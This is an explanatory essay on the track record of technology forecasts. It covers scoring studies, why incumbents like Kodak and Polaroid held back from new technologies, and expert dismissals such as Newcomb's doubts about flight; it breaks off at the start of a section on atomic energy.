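# Why established institutions misjudge transformative technologies, and what that means for AI forecasts

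## How technology forecasts are scored and how often they have been right

Technology forecasting, as defined in the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), includes predicting a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion. Armies forecast because a major weapon system often takes two decades to go from concept to first use. Companies forecast to decide which factories to build, and governments to divide up research money. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) now serve the same purposes, but many concern dates that have not yet arrived. The dates in older forecasts about other technologies have passed, and a small group of researchers has scored those forecasts.

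Many influential technology forecasts come from established institutions, meaning leading firms, expert committees, official agencies and regulators whose position gives their judgement weight. Some have dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, and others have promised one that came decades late or never came. How often they err, and in which direction, depends heavily on what they predicted and who scores the forecasts.

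An institution may be wrong about what a technology can do, what it will cost, or how widely people will use it. A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and when. An adoption forecast predicts how widely people will use it, or what effect its use will have. Cost links the two, because a device that works but costs too much won't be widely used. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter". He was right that reactors would generate power but wrong about the price.

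Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, uses flying cars to illustrate the gap between capability and adoption. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because inventors had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) distinguishes five stages: feasibility, prototype, deployment, commercial adoption and large-scale economic effect. The later stages are probably harder to predict. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened, and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

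### Probabilities and the Brier score

A forecaster who writes "80% by 2000" is much easier to score than one who writes "likely by 2000", at least over many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Most people start out overconfident. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a review of calibration experiments in which untrained people who claimed 90% confidence on harder general-knowledge questions were right 70–80% of the time.

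The Brier score measures this kind of error. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A committee that gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, while one that gave it 40% scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25, so a higher average is worse than having no opinion. In 2022, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy scored 743 of its staff's predictions about grants. The average was 0.217, and there was no clear relation between accuracy and how far ahead the staff were looking.

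A single Brier score is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose that events like the one in the example happen one time in ten. Over many such events, the committee that always says 10% averages 0.09, and the committee that always says 40% averages 0.18. The better committee still scores worse whenever one of the events happens.

That "one time in ten" is a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters can start from it, and people judging forecasts need something like it too, because forecasters can score well by answering easy questions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years.

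### Lists of famous wrong predictions

Popular accounts of failed forecasts mostly collect quotations without scoring them. The business news site Quartz published a typical list of twenty, including Western Union's rejection of the telephone and predictions of jetpacks and flying cars. The list contains only failures, so it can't show how often experts fail. Quartz nonetheless concludes that experts tend to be right about the direction of change and systematically wrong about its pace, a general claim based on twenty hand-picked failures.

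Sceptics who turn out to be right are rarely quoted. In the 1960s, serious people expected human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives before the end of the century, and few remarks from those who correctly doubted them have been collected. Even a perfectly calibrated committee can therefore look too sceptical. If it gives each of a hundred proposed technologies a 10% chance, about ten will arrive, and those ten can be listed as misjudgements even though the forecasts were sound.

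Selective examples can also make forecasters look better than they are. The software engineer Dan Luu scored the old predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that their records were poor throughout, and that they tended to pick out a few hits to sell their next predictions. Muehlhauser similarly complained that in arguments over long-range forecasting, supporters list prescient forecasts while skeptics list disastrous ones.

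Several of the best-known quotations are also doubtful. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but no one has found the remark in a speech or letter from that year. IBM can document a stockholders' meeting in April 1953 at which his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described taking the plans for a new machine, the 701, to some twenty potential customers. The company had expected five orders and received eighteen. If the story began there, it was originally about demand exceeding a forecast.

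There is no contemporary record of Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, saying in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented, though the remark is attributed to him. His official report for that year asked Congress to strengthen the patent system, and the humour magazine *Punch* printed nearly the same line as a joke at about that time. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 of the approach of "that period when human improvement must end", but as a rhetorical flourish in a report about how fast inventions were multiplying.

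The Western Union story is only partly supported by evidence. It usually features an internal memo from 1876 that found the telephone had "too many shortcomings" to be a serious means of communication. Quartz presents the memo as fact, but no original is known. There is better evidence that Western Union refused to buy the patents. Alexander Graham Bell's assistant, Thomas A. Watson (no relation to the IBM family), recalled decades later that the company had turned down an offer to buy them for $100,000. However, Western Union is unlikely to have thought the telephone worthless, because by the end of 1877 it had set up its own telephone company, and it fought Bell's in court until the two settled in 1879.

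Other embarrassing predictions are genuine, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb's doubts about flying machines and the physicist Ernest Rutherford's about atomic power. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, predicted in a 1995 magazine column that the internet would collapse in 1996. In 1997 he put the column in a blender and drank it. Genuine cases can show how a mistake came about, but measuring how often such mistakes happen requires counting the correct predictions too.

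### Marking every forecast in a set

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45% received an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as a pass. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Among the lowest-rated were hibernation, nuclear explosives for excavation, and inexpensive missile defence.

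Kahn and Wiener also left a rough statement of their confidence, which is rare. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred forecasts to come true. He supports this reading with a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1. Those odds imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have given the main hundred more than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast 50%. This reading is open to challenge because Kahn and Wiener also disclaimed any attempt to "predict" the future, but they were overconfident even on milder readings.

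Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further.

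Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only a forecast's time horizon and the method behind it made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than qualitative ones. Expert forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, on time or not, and the team concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods at predicting when. Forecasts from government documents took more interpretation than those from other sources and were no more accurate. The analysts checked 310 forecasts in the project's first round. According to New Space Economy, a 2012 extension collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and the analysts were able to check 1,055 of them.

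Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to repeat the exercise on forecasts of ten years or more. The sixteen source documents came mostly from governments and international bodies, including the United Nations, NASA and the OECD, so this study comes closest to testing established institutions. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Technology forecasts were about average at 37%, and economic forecasts were the worst at 18%. Forecasts that continued a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those from expert panels. Nearly all the panel forecasts came from a 1964 study at the research organisation RAND.

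Mullins reports that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test behind that claim could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Finding no such result for the expert panels does not show that they were better. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find the random-guess baseline convincing.

The most favourable assessment is by Kott and Perconti (2018), two leaders of the US Army's research laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far each statement had come true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half right.

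| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Who judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | Eight outside experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a stated year | Event close to that year (within 30% of the forecast's length) | The research team | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
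| Mullins | 435 forecasts in six fields, ten years or more ahead | The same 30% rule | The research team | 35% (technology 37%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Technology at least half as forecast, available anywhere | Ten US Army scientists | 81% |

### Why the success rates run from 14% to 81%

Much of the spread comes from the definition of success. A forecaster in 2000 might have expected robotic scout vehicles in 2020. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's twenty-year span, or six years, so they would have accepted any arrival between 2014 and 2026. If a company had put one on sale in 2008, they would have marked the forecast wrong, but Kott and Perconti would have marked it right. Kott and Perconti required only that by 2020 a system had passed its qualification tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any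 technologically developed country. They deliberately left out adoption because, they reasoned, armies often field a weapon only when a war requires it. Their 81% is therefore a score for forecasts of capability, not of use.

Before scoring the forecasts, Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements, merged similar ones, and rewrote conditional ones ("possible, if sufficient progress is made") as unqualified predictions. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the original forecasters were calibrated. The judges were Army scientists scoring forecasts about the Army's own field, which may have made them generous.

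A forecaster's score can depend heavily on the judge. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) as right or essentially right. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Such different scores are possible because long-range forecasts are often loosely worded. One 1964 forecast in Mullins's collection was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the date it came true shifts by decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

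Mullins found a 35% success rate for long forecasts, while Fye and colleagues had found 14%. The choice of documents is a likelier cause of this gap than definitions, because both used the 30% rule. Muehlhauser chose Mullins's sources for serious effort, analysis and some awareness of how hard long-range forecasting is, and Fye and colleagues had no such filter. The 30% rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts, from less than a year on a three-year forecast to nine years on a thirty-year one. Mullins found almost the same success rate at ten years (34%), at 11–20 years (33%) and beyond twenty (36%), but because the margin widens, this is no evidence that distant events are as easy to date as near ones.

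The rule also produced some odd marks. The notes that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's 2019 article include a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most readers would call close, but Mullins's team marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, earlier than the margin allowed. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, which seems fair advice about the study's exact percentages.

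Forecasts about information technology do better than the rest under all these different rules. Albright's panel passed about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication and fewer than half in the other fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous systems did better than others. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather, move or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, including 0.50 for line-of-sight weapons such as lasers and guns. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in computing in 1967 and which forecasters could simply follow. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons "far from obvious". If Albright is right, the advantage belongs to fields with a long measured trend, and AI forecasts share it only to the extent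 that they are based on such a trend.

### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimate the time an event will take about as often as they underestimate it. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. These findings appear to contradict the popular beliefs that experts are too conservative and that they are too optimistic. The 2007 article *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, a review of American forecasts since 1950, describes a similar mix. Some technologies, such as the integration systems of the 1980s, fell short of expectations, and others far exceeded them.

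However, the balance between forecasts that were too early and too late is less even than it looks. Mullins could calculate an error in years only when the predicted event had a known date, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis. In most of the other 187 cases, the event had not happened by the time the team checked, so the forecast was too early. Counting those would shift the record towards excessive optimism, but it is unclear by how much, because the sample includes statements about population and national income that were not really about timing.

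The expert panels expected some technologies later than they came, and predicted many others that did not arrive. After Mullins removed a few extreme cases, 58 of their forecasts remained. Of these, 19 had a date of arrival, which was on average about six years earlier than the panels expected. Most of the other 39 did not arrive. Only a third of the panels' forecasts came true, compared with two-thirds of those from numerical trends, which is evidence against Fye and colleagues' view that experts are better judges of whether something will happen. However, the evidence is thin because it comes almost entirely from the 1964 RAND study, whose wording was so loose that some predicted items seemed to exist already. For example, it forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon in 1984, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942.

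Data of this kind rarely include dismissals, because the source documents mostly list things that forecasters expected to happen. An item on Albright's list could be wrong only if it didn't happen. Kott and Perconti did have a few negative forecasts, including one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. But they did not count technologies that appeared when none of their sources had predicted them. They warn that such a miss is as serious as a false promise, because a country may first encounter the weapon in an enemy's hands.

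Wise's study of predictions from 1890–1940 comes closest to comparing sceptics and enthusiasts directly. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific field did not improve it at all.

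## Why leading firms hold back from new technologies

A company may be late to a new technology because it underestimates how good or cheap the technology will become, or because it forecasts correctly but fails to act. Only the first is a forecasting error, but outsiders can rarely tell which happened. The difference matters most for incumbents, the firms that already sell the product a new technology may replace, because they usually know the field best and have the most to lose.

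### Kodak and the digital camera

Eastman Kodak dominated amateur photography for most of the twentieth century and filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital cameras and then smartphones had replaced film. Its staff saw digital photography coming more than twenty years ahead, although people often cite Kodak as a company that failed to do so.

In December 1975 a Kodak engineer, Steven Sasson, finished the first portable digital camera. It weighed eight pounds, took 23 seconds to record a 0.01-megapixel black-and-white picture on a cassette tape, and could show the picture only on a television. According to PetaPixel's *What Kodak Said About Digital Photography in 1975* (2017), Sasson recalled that executives were convinced nobody would ever want to look at their pictures that way. A frame of film held the equivalent of ten megapixels or more, so they had good reason not to sell the camera.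 Sasson also thought it was far from ready. He told colleagues who asked that it would become a commercial reality in 15 to 20 years, according to the Associated Press' *Digital, delayed*. Kodak put its first professional digital camera on sale 16 years later, in 1991, but worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999.

It is less clear whether Kodak also held back to protect its film sales. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, give the low resolution, the high cost and the need for a television as Kodak's reasons. The fact-checking site Snopes cites a *New York Times* article in which Sasson remembered hearing that Kodak could sell the camera but wouldn't, because it would reduce film sales. That remark seems to be about a much better camera that Sasson helped build in 1989, when the technical objections were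 weaker.

Kodak's forecasters predicted the shift to digital photography fairly accurately. For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 of the company's decision-makers and searched its archives. They found forecasts from as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Larry Matteson, a Kodak executive, recalled predicting in a 1979 report that government reconnaissance would switch to digital first, then professional photographers and finally the mass market, all by 2010. *The Economist*, in an article reproduced in *Dead Media Beat* (2012), judged that Matteson was only a few years out.

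In 1981 Sony demonstrated an electronic camera, and Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vince Barabba, ran a large study of how quickly people might adopt such cameras. *How Kodak Failed* (2018), a repost of an article by the consultant Chunka Mui, reports the study's finding that digital photography could replace film but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. Digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002, so the study was right about the threat, and its timeline was, if anything, too short.

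Kodak prepared for digital photography. From the early 1980s it spent a third of its research budget on digital technology, and in 1986 it built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. It also designed products to keep people buying film, including the Photo CD of 1992, which stored scans of film photographs on a disc, and a new film format, launched with four Japanese companies in 1996. The companies expected to sell eight million cameras for the new format in 1997 but sold fewer than half that.

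Kodak's digital products lost $440 million in 1997, the year its chief executive, George Fisher, had expected them to break even. "We thought that digital would come fast," Fisher said. Film was still selling well, and some investors thought Kodak was spending too much on digital. In 1992 the analyst Ty Govatos had called the company's work on electronic photography a "10-year panic" that cost $200–400 million a year.

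When consumers finally bought digital cameras, Kodak sold more of them in the United States than anyone else in 2004 and 2005 but made little money from them. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*, Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division, explains that a good engineer could build a digital camera from parts anyone could buy. Colour film, by contrast, was so hard to make that only two competitors had ever seriously challenged Kodak. The company then bet on home printers, but smartphones soon gave people less reason to print photographs.

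Shih, like Vinokurova and Kapoor, rejects the view that Kodak failed because it wanted to protect film. Their evidence comes partly from the people who made the decisions, including Shih. *Festschrift*, a history of Kodak's research, however, blames a conservative management that kept betting on an outmoded technology. Stephen Waybright, a Kodak engineer until 1997, commented under Shih's article that the strategy was to grow digital products only where they would not take sales from film. Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller rival, spent a similar share of its sales on research and survived by using its chemical skills in other products, such as cosmetics. That suggests Kodak could have avoided its decline, although it had tried something similar. It bought a drug company for $5.1 billion in 1988 but sold it six years later to focus on photography. Whichever causes mattered most, Kodak's long-range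 forecasts were not the problem.

### What an incumbent gains from a new product

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed why a firm might turn down a good new product even if its forecasts were perfect. Suppose an incumbent earns a profit of π0 from its existing product, and a new product would replace it and earn π1. The incumbent gains only π1 − π0, because it gives up the old profit, while an entrant gains all of π1. Economists call this difference the replacement effect. Business writers usually say that the new product "cannibalises" the old one.

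For example, suppose the old product is worth $60 million to the incumbent, and the new one would be worth $100 million but cost $45 million to develop. The incumbent would gain only $40 million by replacing the old product, which is less than the development cost, so it does not develop the new one. An entrant that could take over the whole market would gain $100 million and would develop it.

This assumes that the incumbent keeps its $60 million if it does nothing. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a monopolist may lose much of its profit if someone else launches the new product first. Suppose a rival is ready to launch, and competition between the old and new products would lower prices, so that the rival earns $50 million from the new product and the incumbent earns $20 million from the old one. The rival would still cover its $45 million cost, so the threat is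 real. By launching first, the incumbent would keep the market to itself and earn $100 million instead of $20 million, a gain of $80 million compared with the rival's $50 million.

| Firm | Profit with the new product | Profit without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent with no rival in sight | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Entrant that takes over the whole market | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Incumbent with a rival about to launch | 100 | 20 | 80 |
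| Rival competing with the old product | 50 | 0 | 50 |

(Figures are in millions of dollars, before the $45 million development cost.)

The incumbent has more at stake because one seller can earn more than two competitors combined, in this example $100 million rather than $70 million. Gilbert and Newbery's argument, called pre-emption, implies that a monopolist may innovate earlier than anyone else, and may even keep others out by patenting inventions it never uses.

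Whether replacement or pre-emption is stronger in this example depends on when the incumbent expects a rival to launch. If it expects no rival soon, it should wait, and if it expects a launch next year, it should hurry. Uncertainty about when research will succeed also favours waiting. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that, under such uncertainty, an incumbent may invest less than a challenger in an invention that would wipe out its old product, because each extra dollar brings forward the end of its own profits. Kodak's behaviour roughly fits. Sony's demonstration in 1981 made Kodak's managers take the digital threat seriously, but film remained so profitable that they always had something to lose by moving quickly.

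*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimates these effects in the hard disk drive industry, where successive generations of drives used smaller disks, from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Igami's 2013 draft pooled the four changes of size and found that only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

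To explain this delay, Igami modelled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, and used the firms' actual decisions to estimate the cost of launching the new drives. Igami then simulated the industry again with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

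Incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could launch the new drives more cheaply than entrants could, but they were still late. In the published paper, the replacement effect explained at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants (51% in the draft). Igami suggests that much of what researchers had attributed to sluggish organisations may have been a response to incentives.

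This is the best evidence that incentives alone can hold incumbents back, but it covers one change of product in one industry. The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresees how demand and production costs will develop. If incumbents were more pessimistic than entrants about small drives, the resulting delay would appear in the model as the effect of something else, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much of the delay came from misreading the technology.

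### Judging a technology by what existing customers want

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) uses the same industry to support a different explanation. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, chose disk drives because their generations passed so quickly. He found that the leading firms were good at improving the drives their customers already bought, even when that took difficult new technology. They fell behind on smaller drives, which were technically simple but at first held much less data.

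Around 1980, makers of mainframe computers wanted disk drives that held 300 megabytes or more. The new 8-inch drives held less than 50, so the firms that supplied mainframe makers with 14-inch drives saw little reason to build them. Makers of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, did want a compact drive. New firms sold them 8-inch drives and improved these until they were good enough for mainframes too, and the 14-inch suppliers then lost their old customers. Christensen called this kind of product a disruptive technology. The incumbents had accurately forecast what their customers would buy that year, but they had left out people who were not yet customers.

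The same mistake can distort a forecast of a whole market. In 1958 Paul Barbee, a Kodak sales manager, estimated that the world would eventually need a million office copiers. He extrapolated from Kodak's own offices, which had one machine for every hundred employees. But Kodak's copiers at the time needed special paper and chemicals that stained people's clothes, so his estimate reflected demand for an awkward product. The next year Xerox introduced a machine that copied onto plain paper at the touch of a button, and by 1977 Americans were spending $2.9 billion a year on plain-paper copying.

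In a more famous example, AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, is supposed to have asked the consultancy McKinsey in about 1980 how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, and to have been told 900,000. The United States alone had about 109 million subscribers by the end of 2000. Most retellings seem to go back to an October 1999 article in *The Economist*, which cited no document. It said that the consultants had noted the heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and high price of calls. The article's figure was for the whole world, but many later versions apply it only to the United States. McKinsey does not appear to have published the study.

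*The Economist* also said that the forecast had persuaded AT&T to leave the market. That can't be the whole explanation, because the company's break-up in 1984 gave its local mobile business to the new regional telephone companies. AT&T returned to the market in 1994 by buying McCaw Cellular, a mobile operator, for more than $11 billion. The story about the forecast may well be true, but the Kodak estimate is better evidence because *Barron's* printed it in 1958, before anyone knew the outcome.

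A new technology often finds its first buyers outside the market its inventors had in mind. *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth* (Anthony, 2025) gives the example of the transistor, which Bell Labs developed to replace vacuum tubes in communications networks. Early transistors were unreliable and took decades to reach the networks. Hearing aids were the first commercial market because a small part that gave off no heat was useful in them even if it sometimes failed.

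### Knowledge built into the organisation

A firm's expertise can mislead it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Almost every new generation of aligner had a new market leader, even though the old leaders had usually invested heavily in the next machine. Henderson and Clark attributed this to large changes in how the parts worked together, even though the parts themselves changed little. A company's departments, routines and habits of communication reflect how the parts of its current product fit together, so its engineers may not notice when that arrangement changes.

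One of these companies, Kasper Instruments, made contact aligners, which press the patterned mask against the wafer. The next generation, proximity aligners, kept a small gap between mask and wafer during exposure, so the machine had to set the gap much more accurately. Kasper treated its proximity aligner as a modified contact aligner, and the machine performed poorly. When Canon brought out a successful one, Kasper's engineers examined it and wrongly dismissed it as a copy of their own. This may partly explain why Wise found that expertise in a field did not make predictions about it more accurate.

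In a 1993 paper, Henderson compared the effects of incentives and competence in the same industry. Incumbents concentrated their spending on incremental improvements, as the replacement effect predicts. When they did attempt a radical change, their research was less productive than that of entrants. Incentives and competence therefore both held incumbents back, whereas the incumbents in Igami's study of disk drives had lower costs than entrants.

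Beliefs about how to make money can be just as hard to change. *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) traces the history of Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras. By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging, and by 1992 it had a working digital camera prototype with much higher resolution than its competitors' models. It did not launch a digital camera until 1996, when the market was already crowded.

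Polaroid's engineers understood digital imaging. But the company had always sold cameras cheaply and made its profit on film, and senior managers did not believe a business could thrive by selling cameras alone. They kept asking for a digital product with something like film to sell alongside it. Kodak hesitated over copiers in the 1970s for a similar reason. It was used to selling through dealers, while copier companies rented machines to offices and charged by the page.

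### How often incumbents fail

Researchers picked nearly all of these cases because they were failures. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis (2000) instead collected 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products, going back to the nineteenth century, and looked up who had introduced each one. To count as radical, an innovation had to use a substantially different technology and give customers substantially more for their money. Outsiders introduced slightly more than half of the innovations over the whole period, but large firms and incumbents introduced the majority of those since the Second World War. The usual account of incumbents missing new technologies therefore fits the earlier period better.

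Their count includes only products that reached the market, so it doesn't measure how long an incumbent held an invention before selling it. Kodak would have counted as an innovating incumbent if it had been the first to sell digital cameras to consumers, however long it had waited after 1975.

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh re-examined 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples. They asked experts on each industry whether four parts of the theory held: incumbents were steadily improving their products, the improvements went beyond what customers needed, incumbents could have responded to the new technology but did not, and they declined as a result. Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) fitted all four. The test is demanding and the experts had the benefit of hindsight, but Christensen and his co-author had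 themselves used these cases to illustrate the theory.

King and Baatartogtokh's condition that incumbents be able to respond is the most relevant to whether firms misjudge, because some incumbents see the change but lack the skills or money to follow it. In *Blind to Disruption*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank writes that only one of more than 4,000 American carriage makers became a car company, and he blames leaders who could not imagine a different world. But he also points out that cars needed steel, engines and electrical systems, and that most carriage firms were too small to pay for new factories. Even with a perfect forecast, a carriage maker might have done best to keep making carriages until the orders stopped.

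In "The Disruption Machine," a 2014 *New Yorker* article, the historian Jill Lepore argued that Christensen had handpicked his cases and that many supposed victims of disruption had done well. Seagate, which Christensen described as late to 3.5-inch drives, was the largest disk drive company in 1997, the year *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out. Christensen also predicted in 2007 that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone.

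In an interview with *Bloomberg Businessweek*, Christensen agreed that people used the word "disruption" far too loosely but complained that Lepore had ignored later work that refined the theory. He and two colleagues later argued that the iPhone was best understood as a disruption of the laptop, because it gave people another way to get online. That may be true, but the theory is of little use for forecasting if people can use it to identify the disrupted product only after the event.

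Lepore's objection about Seagate applies to the claim that incumbents who adopt a technology late are doomed. Incumbents do seem to adopt late, at least in disk drives, where Christensen and Igami both found a delay and disagreed only about its cause. The evidence does not support the broader claim that leading firms generally fail to see new technologies coming. Kodak and Polaroid both saw digital photography coming, and in Chandy and Tellis's count, incumbents introduced most of the radical products after World War II.

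A leading firm's inaction is weak evidence that a technology won't work, because the firm may be protecting existing profits, as some people think Google was when it held back its chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its public statements may be no more reliable. Shih writes that Kodak's management for many years avoided talking publicly about the decline of film, for fear of speeding it up. Critics took the silence to mean that the company had not understood what was happening.

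## Why expert committees call new technologies impossible or distant

Scientists who advise governments usually have no old product to protect, so the replacement effect can't explain why they dismiss a technology. More often, the mistake is in their reasoning. An expert works out, often correctly, that the known designs will fail, then concludes that the technology is impossible or far off. That conclusion holds only if every other design fails too, including those nobody has thought of. Colleagues check the calculation, find no error and agree. But they learned the same methods and tend to overlook the same alternatives, so agreement among ten of them may be worth little more than one opinion.

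Suppose the known design has no chance of working within twenty years, but ten others each have an independent 5% chance. The probability that at least one works is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An expert who examined only the known design would put the probability at zero. In practice, nobody can count the designs that nobody has thought of, so the 40% estimate is no easier to defend than the estimate of zero.

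The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways of making this mistake, in a 1962 chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert has the known facts right but does not allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example of the second was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by the light they give off or absorb, proved him wrong within decades.

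Clarke also proposed a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. He supported it with anecdotes and did not count how often such scientists were right. Clarke himself could be too optimistic. In a talk around 1970 about life in 2001, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by then.

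### Flying machines

Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve was the astronomer Simon Newcomb. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a 1901 magazine article, Newcomb wrote that the first successful flying machine would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". He gave further reasons for doubt in October 1903. One, explained in *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the time, was that if a machine grows without changing shape, its weight increases with the cube of its length but its wing area only with the square. In a machine twice as long, each square foot of wing therefore has to carry twice the weight. Another was the difficulty of landing. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), Newcomb argued that an aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, and that once the flyer stops, "he falls a dead mass".

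Newcomb pictured an enlarged copy of a small model that flies at several hundred feet per second, and such a machine would face these difficulties. But a designer can change the shape and lighten the structure, and a wing lifts more at higher speed. Eight weeks after the article, the Wright brothers made their first flight, covering 120 feet in twelve seconds against a strong wind. People had already landed gliders many times. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute described full-sized gliders whose riders kept their balance mostly by moving their feet, with larger movements only when landing.

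Newcomb had some recent evidence for his view, because a government-funded aeroplane built by Samuel Langley had fallen into the Potomac two weeks before his article. His supposed proof covered only "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force", a phrase that Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted against him after a long-distance flight in 1911. Today in Science History quotes another line from the 1903 article, in which he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents. Newcomb therefore expected flight to need a scientific discovery, when better engineering was enough.

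### Atomic energy

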